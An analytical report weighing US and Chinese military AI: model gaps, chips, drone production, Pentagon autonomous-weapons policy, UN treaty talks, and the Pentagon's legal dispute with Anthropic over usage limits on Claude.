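In 2022, Li Hao and Du Yanbo gave one of the few clear warnings among the 140 articles, writing that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI could be "detrimental" to the PLA's modernization and bring confusion and disorder. Most of the other authors wanted faster adoption. The study selected articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title, so it probably found a higher share of enthusiasts than a broader search would have.

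*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026), a RAND review of more than 100 publications from January 2024 to July 2025, found that PLA authors had many worries about reliability. They feared that models would invent facts, that enemies would feed the models false signals, and that officers would stop looking at information the software hadn't selected. In June 2026 the *PLA Daily* also called sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear, a "severe threat", according to *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026).

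Warnings of an arms race were rarer and usually about other countries' weapons. In 2024 Shi Haiming and two colleagues at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology warned that autonomous weapons would make it easier for "an individual hegemonic country" to intervene abroad, plainly meaning the United States. In the same article they predicted that groups of uncrewed weapons would become the "main actors" in war. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of accidental escalation or of AI escaping human control, though some of the writers Bresnick had studied earlier worried about escalation.

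The warnings about reliability seem to have had some influence on research. PLA scientists are studying how to reduce false answers, protect AI systems from attack and train officers to use them. The *PLA Daily* has also promised for years that AI will not replace commanders, but Lim doubts that the PLA can keep that promise in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026). These efforts are meant to make military AI work better, and don't show that the PLA has given up any weapon because of the risk.

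Any influence from the warnings about an arms race is harder to find. Chinese diplomats express similar concerns at the United Nations, but in July 2026 Xi Jinping called for wider military use of AI and autonomous technology, as the Ukrainian news site Internetua reported. Six months earlier, Chinese state television reported that researchers at Shi's university were testing software to control drone swarms.

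## Is the United States behind China in military AI?

The United States is ahead on most measures. American companies have the best AI models and far more computing power, and American forces have used AI to help find targets in a war. But China makes many more drones, and it may get new software to its troops faster, though outsiders can't measure that well. The table covers seven measures, with a rating in the last column of how directly a lead in each would help in a fight.

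| Measure | Who leads | By how much | Evidence | Bearing on war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | United States | About 3 months in December 2026, 7 on average since 2023 | Good, for public models | Indirect, except in hacking |
| Computing power and chips | United States | Perhaps 5 to 1 in early 2025 | Fair, but old | Indirect |
| Drone output | China | Many times over, in small drones | Good for civilian drones, poor for military ones | Direct, within the drones' range |
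| Decision-support software in service | United States, in observed use | Unknown | Fair for American systems, poor for Chinese ones | Direct |
| Operational experience | United States | Several recent wars against no major war since 1979 | Good | Direct, though mostly against weaker enemies |
| Trained people | Unclear | Unknown | Poor | Direct |
| Speed of acquisition | China in ships and drones, unclear in software | No common measure | Mixed | Direct, above all in a long war |

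### The official assessments

In its March annual threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) wrote that the United States had the "leading position" in AI innovation, including the design of advanced chips. It called China the most capable competitor and said it aims to take the lead by 2030. The agencies also wrote that China was spreading AI quickly through its economy and abroad, thanks to its many engineers, large datasets and government money. Their section on AI did not compare the two countries' armed forces, so the assessment supports the claim that the United States leads in AI technology but doesn't establish which country has the better weapons.

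The Department of War's latest annual report on China, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, came out on 23 December 2025 and mostly covers 2024. Its opening summary warns that China "continues to accelerate" its development of military AI, but the details in the body are less dramatic. According to the report, Chinese language models had narrowed the gap with the American ones "currently leading the field". AI and uncrewed systems were appearing more often in PLA exercises, and hackers linked to the Chinese state had used AI to study networks and refine their commands. But the PLA was still working out its theory and doctrine for intelligentized warfare.

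The Pentagon also reported several Chinese aims and expectations, which are a different kind of evidence from the observations above. For example, China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. That expectation concerns the whole PLA, and the Pentagon did not endorse it as a forecast or attribute it to AI.

Some critics think the official view is too relaxed. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) accuses the agencies of understating cyber risks and China's strategy towards Taiwan. The agencies have underestimated rivals before, as with Soviet missiles in the 1960s. But misjudging China's plans for Taiwan would not mean they are wrong about whose AI is better.

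### Three months behind

The best public models are American, and the best models anyone can download are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them on 3 December 2026 using the Progress Index, a scale the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337.

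Because 31 points is hard to interpret, Raschka looked up when a public closed model had first reached Kimi's score. Claude Fable 5.1 had done so 93 days earlier. The best downloadable American model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier. So China leads by about three months among downloadable models, which an army can run on its own computers without asking the developer.

The figure of 93 days depends partly on the date. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. Comparing lags at release shows the trend more fairly. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Three models are too few to prove much, but Chinese companies seem to be catching up.

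Epoch AI, a research group that merges many benchmarks into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In a separate analysis, it found that the best downloadable models, from any country, had been an average of four months behind since January 2026.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index seems to contradict this. According to Business Today (2026), it found that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed" and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model was only 2.7% ahead. But a small gap in scores can still mean a real lag. In December, Kimi's score was 92% of Claude's, yet it was three months behind, which is a long time in this field.

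The gap can also be much wider on a task that matters to armed forces. Moonshot claimed in July that Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, according to Chris McGuire in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). American and British government testers then examined its hacking skills in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their tests measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) gives K3's overall score as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

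That result is already out of date. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro three months later, and Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it excels at software security. It also overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's other scale, the Intelligence Index. 佘 (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After two quiet months for Chinese models, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?") that Artificial Analysis expected the gap between the best downloadable and closed models on that index to shrink from 12 points to 3 once Moonshot released the weights.

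By 4 December the gap was back to 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). American companies had released stronger models in November. Some of the change could also come from the index itself, because Artificial Analysis changes its tests between versions. Depending on the week they chose, writers could have reported that the gap had nearly vanished or, six weeks later, that it was as wide as ever.

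Nobody knows whether the gap will widen or narrow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and an American crackdown on distillation. 佘 points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies had made distillation harder. This is evidence against the view that Chinese companies only copy. But K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so it is weaker evidence that Moonshot could build its next model from scratch under the same restrictions.

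### Why better models may not mean better forces

A drone that has to recognise a ship cannot carry a frontier model. It needs a small program that runs on a cheap chip without a radio link, and the quality of that program depends more on good training images of ships than on a good chatbot. Command software needs access to secret networks, sensors that share data, and officers who know when to distrust it. A country can have the world's best models while its military lacks all of these.

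This is why many people think the speed of adoption matters more than the lead in models. Suppose Chinese models are *L* months behind American ones. The US armed forces take *A* months to put a new model into service, and the PLA takes *C* months. American troops are then using technology that is *A* months behind the American frontier, while Chinese troops are *L* + *C* months behind it. The Americans have the better model in the field only if

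*A* < *L* + *C*

If Chinese models lag American ones by three months, and the Pentagon takes 12 months to adopt a new model while the PLA takes six, Chinese troops would be three months ahead. If the lag were seven months, American troops would be one month ahead. These adoption times are invented, because neither government publishes real ones, but the example shows that ordinary bureaucratic delay could cancel a three-month lead in models.

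China's open models could help the PLA. A PLA unit can download Kimi or DeepSeek and start using it the same day, while an American unit that wants the best American model needs an agreement with the company that owns it. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) raises a related worry, that the United States has bet on frontier models that may be losing ground to cheaper, open ones.

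The argument has two limits. First, installing a program is only the start, so an army that rushes bad software to its troops has a low *C* but gains nothing. Second, in hacking, the model does much of the work itself. A better model that finds a flaw three months early could be useful the same day, so in hacking a lead in models is close to a military lead.

### Chips

China's clearest weakness is computing power. The Department of War judged that in 2024 China was still behind the West in the most advanced AI chips. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China about 15%. They found only a fraction of the world's machines, and Chinese owners have good reasons to hide theirs, so the true ratio could be quite different from five to one.

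Chinese companies have found several ways around the shortage. According to the Pentagon, Huawei used shell companies to get about two million chip dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. DeepSeek and its parent company stockpiled about 50,000 Nvidia chips, and DeepSeek's engineers worked out how to get more from older ones. In May 2024 the Chinese government put another $47.5 billion into the country's semiconductor industry. Huawei's founder has said that a group of Chinese companies intends to produce 70% of what the country's chip supply chain needs by 2028, but this is only a goal, and the remaining 30% could include the hardest parts.

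The shortage probably hurts Chinese AI companies much more than it hurts the PLA. DeepSeek's stockpile alone is 3,000 times the size of the PLA laboratory's order for 16 Nvidia chips. Chips would matter more directly if armed forces came to depend on huge numbers of AI agents working at once, for example to search enemy networks for flaws. If both sides had equally good agents, the side with five times as many chips could run five times as many agents.

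### The best case for a Chinese lead

The strongest argument that China is ahead in part of military AI begins with its civilian drone industry. Chinese companies, above all DJI, make most of the world's small civilian drones, and China dominates the supply of motors, batteries and other parts. In November 2025 Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll told Reuters that the US Army was buying about 50,000 drones a year. He estimated that Russia and Ukraine were each making roughly 4 million a year, and thought China could probably make more than double that.

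Numbers like these could decide a long war. The intelligence agencies noted in their 2026 assessment that armies cannot keep replacing expensive, slow-to-build weapons in a long, high-intensity conflict, and that some have made up for poor quality by using large numbers of cheap weapons. They also described both sides in Ukraine inventing new tactics and countermeasures within weeks. A country with thousands of drone engineers and parts suppliers is well placed to keep up with that pace.

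China also makes larger military drones. It has supplied armed drones to ten countries, including Pakistan, Egypt and Serbia. In December 2024 it launched an amphibious assault ship with an electromagnetic catapult, which the Pentagon expects to carry drones. In October 2024 a Rocket Force drone unit provided reconnaissance for the first time during an exercise around Taiwan.

CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026) describes an estimate by a Washington consultancy, published in early December 2026, that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States. Such estimates depend heavily on how analysts convert yuan into dollars and how much secret spending they assume. Most of the money goes to equipment such as ships and missiles, which may contain very little AI.

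Driscoll compared how many drones China could make with how many the US Army was buying, which is the mistake Senator Symington made about missiles in 1958. Driscoll also wanted the Army to buy at least a million drones within two or three years, which gave him a reason to stress Chinese capacity, though that doesn't make his figure wrong. Even if China could make only a tenth as many drones as he thought, it could still make many more than the US Army was buying.

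Range is a bigger problem. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, and most small quadcopters can fly only 10 or 20 km. They would be very useful to troops who had already landed on Taiwan, but almost useless for getting troops there or for attacking an American base in Japan. China would need its larger drones for that, and the PLA does not publish how many it has.

The third weak point is that a drone can contain almost no AI. At China's Zhuhai airshow in November 2024, manufacturers displayed a model of a fighter that would control robotic wingmen, along with launchers for drone swarms. The Pentagon concluded that the advertised AI features were either "aspirational" or modest and meant for narrow uses. Chinese uncrewed systems that supposedly used AI to navigate and coordinate still generally needed people to choose fixed targets in advance, fly them by remote control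 or give them substantial help in other ways.

This is the most useful public evidence on Chinese swarms because it is about what the products could do. But it is two years old, and AI has improved enormously since then, so China may well have a working swarm by now. The public evidence supports the claim that China leads in making drones, which is a large advantage on its own, but it doesn't settle whether China also leads in the AI that controls them.

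### The best case against one

The strongest argument on the other side is that the PLA has never used any of this in a war. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. The United States used AI to help find targets in Iran this year, so American officers have had to act on the software's suggestions with lives at stake and have seen some of the results. The procurement records show that the PLA wants similar software, but not that ordinary units rely on it.

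Some reports claim more. The headline of ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) presents the two House committees' findings as evidence of use, but the records the article describes are mostly requests. The article also mentions a finding that people linked to a PLA cyber intelligence unit had repeatedly visited the headquarters of the AI company Zhipu, most recently in August. Nobody has disclosed what they discussed. If the PLA is getting help directly from developers, procurement notices would not show it.

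The absence of visible Chinese systems is only limited evidence that China lacks them. Analysts failed to find Iraq's nuclear program in 1990 because it was easy to hide, and command software on a closed network is much easier to hide. The United States leads in observed use and probably in actual use too, since the PLA could not have had wartime practice in secret, but the actual lead might be smaller than the observed one.

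The PLA gets a lot of peacetime practice. Taiwan detected about 2,771 Chinese military aircraft in its air defence identification zone in 2024, up from about 1,703 the year before, and the PLA ran 38 joint air and sea patrols around the island. These flights teach crews to work together and collect data on how Taiwan responds. They can't show whether the PLA's data links would keep working under serious jamming, because Taiwan has good reason to save its best jamming for a war.

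Chinese officers worry about this themselves and call the bad habits of a long peace "peace disease". *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study of whether the PLA is ready for battle, draws on interviews with soldiers, sailors and pilots from countries including India, Japan and the Philippines who had encountered the PLA directly. It ends with a chapter on how to exploit the PLA's weaknesses.

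American experience against Iran is a limited guide to a war with China, which could attack American satellites, networks and bases in ways Iran could not. Software that worked while the United States controlled the air might fail without that control, and officers who had learned to trust it could be slower to notice the failure than officers who had never had it.

Command problems count against China as well. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, highlights the Pentagon's account of "widespread removals" of Chinese generals and admirals, including some not previously reported in public. Officers who have seen their superiors removed may not want to be the first to rely on new software in an operation. The purges could help China in the long run, though, if they removed the people who were buying equipment that didn't work.

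Trained people are the hardest thing to compare. The agencies credit China with a large pool of AI talent, but engineers at Moonshot don't help a brigade that can't keep its servers running. An earlier Pentagon report, quoted in DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025), said PLA researchers had complained that they lacked staff who knew foreign languages and cultures well enough to produce convincing propaganda. The Pentagon noted that generative AI might solve this. So AI can make up for some shortages of skilled people, and an army with more of those shortages may gain more from it.

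It isn't clear that American personnel are well trained either. When the Pentagon gave its workforce commercial chatbots in December 2025, DefenseScoop reported mixed reviews and many questions from users. But more than a million people had tried the chatbot platform within months, so the Pentagon is not always as slow as it was with the Dark Eagle missile. No public record shows how often the PLA's suppliers meet their own short deadlines.

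### Which gap claims hold up?

The public evidence contradicts the general claim that China is ahead in military AI. It also contradicts the claim that Chinese breakthroughs have erased the American lead in models, which was 93 days in early December. But that lead is only a matter of months, and China is far ahead in making small drones. Better American language models would not help much against thousands of those drones.

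Public information is not enough to test the claim that China adopts AI faster, or the claim that Chinese swarms would work against an enemy who was jamming them. Testing the first claim would require knowing when each side's ordinary units began using models of the same quality, and whether those units did anything useful with them. These may be the most important questions on the list, but confident answers in either direction go beyond the evidence.

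The separate claim that America must not come second depends on what happens if AI starts to improve itself, and none of the seven measures can settle that.

Forecasts can at least be checked once their dates pass. Eric Schmidt's forecast that China would be better than the United States by 2025 was wrong by Epoch AI's measure, because every frontier model was still American. The AI commission's more careful warning, which depended on current trends continuing, runs until 2031. If China is still behind then, the commission's defenders can say Washington changed those trends by restricting exports of advanced chips in 2022.

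## How is Chinese competition used against limits on autonomous weapons?

The AI commission that warned in 2021 of a possible Chinese lead also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it doubted that China and Russia would obey one. Opponents of limits argue that if a rival is going to build weapons that choose their own targets, the United States cannot accept rules that slow its own development of them. Even if they are right about China, the case for each rule also depends on what the United States would give up under it and what the rule would prevent.

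### The rules at stake

Three kinds of limit come up in this debate.

| Limit | Who sets it | What it demands | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | Human judgement, testing and a senior review | The Pentagon can rewrite it |
| A treaty (proposed) | Governments, mainly through UN talks | A ban on some weapons and human control over others | The member states must agree |
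| A supplier's terms | An AI company | No use of its model for certain purposes | The company and the Pentagon can renegotiate |

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though many people believe it does and a number of news reports have said so. The Congressional Research Service states that American policy prohibits neither developing nor using them. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. Some weapons fall between the two, choosing targets themselves while an operator watches and can stop them.

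The directive does not require a "human in the loop" either. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the last revision that the phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy. Yet in 2026 a defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cited the directive to give assurance that a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may be what the armed forces do in practice, but the directive does not require it.

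The Pentagon requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government has called "appropriate" a flexible term. If a commander established that the only vehicles in a valley were enemy tanks and then released drones to hunt there for an hour, that could count as appropriate judgment even if nobody approved the individual strikes.

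Three senior officials have to approve a weapon covered by the directive before development starts, and three have to approve it again before it enters service. Testers must show that it works against an enemy using countermeasures, and must retest it if machine learning changes how it behaves. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for "urgent military need", but must now tell Congress. Outsiders can't judge how strict the process is, because Pentagon officials would not tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had gone through it.

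In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The Pentagon had apparently not published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require that operators be able to intervene, that weapons keep records of how they chose targets, and that the Pentagon log failures and near misses. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which mostly follows a Democratic bill. The draft would do little to limit autonomous weapons as such, since the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

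Treaty supporters want more than the directive provides. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others, and noted that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones. About 30 countries have called for a ban. The United Nations had set 2026 as the target for a binding agreement. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reported that the talks had not achieved their main goals, partly because governments still disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is. The main talks, held under the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, require consensus, so any large military power can block an agreement.

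### What officials have said about China

The 2021 commission cited China most explicitly. In its final report, it opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, arguing that the weapons were hard to define, compliance was hard to verify, and Russia and China would probably not keep their promises. But it also proposed that the United States declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and ask Russia and China for the same commitment, so it thought some Chinese promises were worth having. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

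Robert Work, the commission's vice chairman, made a different argument in January 2021. According to Reuters, he expected autonomous weapons to make fewer mistakes than people do in battle, and said it was a "moral imperative" to at least pursue this hypothesis. His argument doesn't depend on China, because fewer mistakes would be a reason for the United States to want these weapons whoever its rivals were. American diplomats had made a similar case in a 2018 paper for the UN talks, claiming that automated targeting could make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian deaths.

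The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is the strongest official statement in favour of speed. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the armed forces to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ..." (Department of War, 2026). In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what its designers and users intend. Hegseth did not define the word, estimate either risk or give an argument for the comparison. The Decoder reports that the Navy has since repeated the line in its own strategy.

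The six-page strategy never mentions China. Hegseth wrote of "adversaries" and an "AI arms race", and told the armed forces to "build on" an existing American lead. His claim is about the harm of losing that lead, so evidence that China is behind would not rebut it.

Hegseth also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by law. The directive is Pentagon policy, so the board could perhaps waive parts of it unless the Senate succeeds in turning it into law. The strategy lists testing and certification in a sentence about eliminating "blockers", but the sentence is so badly written that it could mean either speeding up tests or getting rid of them. A critic in Inkstick complained that the Pentagon now measures success by how fast it adopts technology rather than how well the technology works. That is a little unfair, because Hegseth also ordered measures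 of "mission impact", though he did put speed first.

Trump's June memorandum refers to "competitors", again without naming China, and accuses them of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". It offers no evidence for this. The Pentagon's latest report on China had found that supposedly autonomous Chinese systems still generally depended on people, though China could have reduced human oversight since then.

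Senators and officials also use the argument less formally. Republican senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any discussion of the rules has to include what adversaries are doing. The Congressional Research Service notes that defence officials have said the United States may be "compelled" to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), when more than 1,300 AI workers called for slower development of AI in general, people inside the administration replied, "What about China?" because they feared losing a lead they put at about six months.

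In December 2023 the United States voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on the dangers of autonomous weapons, but in late 2025 it voted against a UN resolution on the subject, as Russia did. China abstained both times.

### China's very narrow ban

China says it would support a binding treaty once conditions are ripe. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, it proposed banning autonomous weapons that have all of the following features:

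- they are lethal
- they operate without human control throughout the mission
- nobody can stop them after launch
- they kill indiscriminately
- they learn by themselves in ways that go beyond what people expected

China's proposed ban would not cover a drone that selected and killed soldiers without human approval if its operator could still recall it. Few armies would want a weapon that nobody could stop and that killed indiscriminately, so China would give up almost nothing. China also said that other autonomous weapons should remain under human control, but that phrase is about as flexible as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment".

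China's position supports the commission's suspicion that Beijing would not accept a meaningful limit, but the United States has not offered China one. In November 2023 the State Department issued a nonbinding declaration on the responsible military use of AI. A year later 58 states had endorsed it, but China had not.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the third kind of limit, a company refuses to let the armed forces use its product for certain purposes. Anthropic was the first company to put the most advanced kind of AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and it received a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to The Cipher Brief. It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers, but still barred them from using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The first ban was stricter than the Pentagon's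 directive, which allows autonomous weapons after a review.

In his January strategy, Hegseth ordered that contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, drawing on the later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until the 27th to accept that term. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed "a significant supply chain risk", a label no American company had received before. Three days later the Pentagon ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

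The Pentagon used two separate laws, so the case went to two courts. Anthropic (2026) explained the difference in its brief to the appeals court in Washington.

| Date in 2026 | Court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Blocks the first designation for the time being | |
| 8 April | | Declines to block the second |
| 27 August | Sets the first designation aside as retaliation for Anthropic's speech | |
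| 25 September | | Upholds the second, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the court to rehear the case |

Anthropic argued in its petition that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was apparently still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. In three major cases since 2018, the full court had reversed smaller panels that sided with the executive.

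Officials based the designation mainly on who controls the software. The judges in the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly defends the Pentagon, arguing that it cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. Trump accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the government. In his June memorandum, he ordered agencies to ensure that no company "or adversary" could disable an AI system that American forces depend on.

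These objections would apply even if China had no AI. An army does not want to discover during an operation that its supplier disapproves. Competition with China was part of the background, since the "any lawful use" rule came from a strategy about winning a race, but it was not the main reason officials gave.

Critics of the designation also invoked national rivalry. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told The Cipher Brief that treating American AI companies as security risks was "a strategic gift to Beijing". The National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems and to test whether it could break into foreign networks. A former senior official told reporters that stopping this would have been "unilateral disarmament". In July the Air Force ordered contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons software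 by 1 September, but within a month told them they could disregard the order for now.

### Four premises

Set out in full, the argument against a limit has four premises:

1. China is ahead in autonomous weapons, or close behind.
2. China accepts no such limit.
3. The limit slows American forces materially.
4. The resulting loss outweighs the risk that dropping the limit would add.

Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, applies a similar test to the case for deregulating AI in general. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that a lead would not last, that rules do not slow a country down, and that racing does not make it safer. Weapons need a separate test, because a rule that hardly affects a chatbot company could matter a great deal to a ship under attack.

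### Is China close, and would it accept a limit?

The first premise is easy to satisfy, since it is fair to call China "close". Chinese AI models are a few months behind American ones, and China makes far more small drones than the United States, though nobody outside China knows how well its drones choose targets by themselves. But people who oppose limits can use almost any result, arguing that the United States must catch up if China is ahead or protect its lead if China is behind. The premise therefore adds little to their argument.

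Abiri argues that leads in AI vanish too quickly to justify giving up safety for them, and cites a gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. A supporter of speed could answer that a lead of a few months might decide a war that starts at the wrong time. That is possible, but if leads are short-lived, any Chinese lead would also be short, which makes falling behind less frightening.

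The second premise has better support. China's proposed ban would restrict almost nothing, and a stricter treaty would be very hard to verify. American satellites could count missile launchers in 1961, but a photograph of a drone doesn't show whether it waits for a human to approve an attack. Anduril's Altius drones could carry out a whole mission without an operator but reportedly need one to make the final decision, according to Just Security. An army could remove that kind of requirement with a software update after the inspectors had left, so a treaty that depended on software settings would rely heavily on trust.

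Supporters of a treaty can reasonably reply that some limits would be easier to check than others. If the rules required weapons to keep records of how they chose targets, investigators could examine those records after a suspicious attack, though a government might withhold or forge them. Supporters can also point out that governments can reach narrower agreements, as Biden and Xi did on nuclear weapons, though that agreement is also hard to verify.

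A country may also benefit from a limit that its rival breaks. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention, which had no inspections, and secretly built a huge biological weapons program. This strongly supports the commission's fear of empty promises. But it doesn't show that the United States should have kept its own biological weapons, which were hard to control and added little to its thousands of nuclear warheads.

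Chinese cheating matters most to a treaty whose value lies in restraining China. It matters much less to Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon adopted unilaterally. One stated purpose of the directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), is to make failures less likely and less harmful. American soldiers need protection from a malfunctioning American drone whether or not Chinese soldiers have the same protection.

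### Do the limits slow American forces?

A rule can delay a weapon's development or slow it down in combat, and these are different problems.

There is little public evidence that the directive causes serious delays in development. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the 2023 revision added no major new restrictions, and that its new flowchart and working group turned a vague process into one program managers could follow. Abiri claims more broadly that good rules often speed up innovation, but much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation. The Pentagon could settle the matter by publishing how long its reviews take, but it doesn't, so the delays could be worse than they look from outside.

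The Pentagon is expanding its autonomous forces quickly. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to have a new command for drones and robots partly working by 1 October 2027. The project's leaders want "service-like" powers over buying equipment and new career paths for robotics specialists, which suggests that purchasing and staffing are holding them back. A lighter review would not fix those problems, nor would it have prevented the booster failures that delayed the Dark Eagle missile.

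Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons probably caused no immediate delay. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the forbidden purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It also had other suppliers, and an official said it had recently started using a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Thayer's worry about uncertainty is more serious, because the Pentagon's intentions could change in a war and the two sides might disagree about which uses were autonomous. Anthropic's lawyers replied that the Pentagon could simply have declined to buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). This is a good argument against the blacklisting, but it doesn't show that the company's limit was harmless, because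 the NSA evidently thought nothing else could do the same work as Mythos.

In combat, the case against limits is sometimes very strong. Suppose 30 drones are approaching a ship at 50 metres a second, and its radar detects them 10 km away, giving the crew 200 seconds to respond. If an operator needs 15 seconds to approve each shot, the crew can fire at only 13 drones before the rest arrive. But if the operator can approve the ship's defence once and then watch for mistakes, 185 seconds remain for shooting.

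The directive already allows for this by exempting from the senior review certain operator-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. The example is therefore a decisive objection to requiring a person to approve every shot, but not to the Pentagon's actual rule.

Jamming is a harder problem for a human-approval requirement. A drone that needs approval to attack is useless when the enemy jams its radio link, and China would certainly try to do that. The requirement could therefore put the United States at a serious disadvantage, and its supporters should admit this.

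### Is the speed worth the risk?

Suppose an American commander sends 100 drones against a landing force, and jamming leaves 40 in contact with their operators. If the drones need an operator to attack, and half of those 40 hit their targets, the attack scores 20 hits. If the drones can choose targets alone, all 100 can attack. At the same success rate they score 50 hits, and if 5% strike the wrong thing, there are also five mistakes. A commander defending an island might reasonably accept those five mistakes for 30 more hits.

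But an enemy able to jam radios can also use decoys. If decoys cut the autonomous drones' success rate to 20% and raise their error rate to 30%, 100 drones hit 20 correct targets and attack 30 wrong ones, which could include fishing boats or friendly troops. That is no more hits than the drones that asked permission scored, assuming their human operators saw through the decoys. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could favour either choice. Finding them requires testing the drones against people who are trying to fool them.

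Work's hypothesis that machines will make fewer mistakes needs the same test. Realistic trials will help autonomous weapons enter service if it is correct, but if it is wrong, fielding them early will kill people whom human operators would have spared. Either way, the "moral imperative" is a reason to keep the testing that the directive requires. The Senate committee wants the Pentagon's independent testing office to do more of this testing, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

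Human approval doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Early in the war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had listed as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. An operator who trusts a bad target list will approve the wrong building. Work could fairly cite such mistakes as a reason to try letting machines decide, but a machine using the same list would also have hit the school, possibly sooner.

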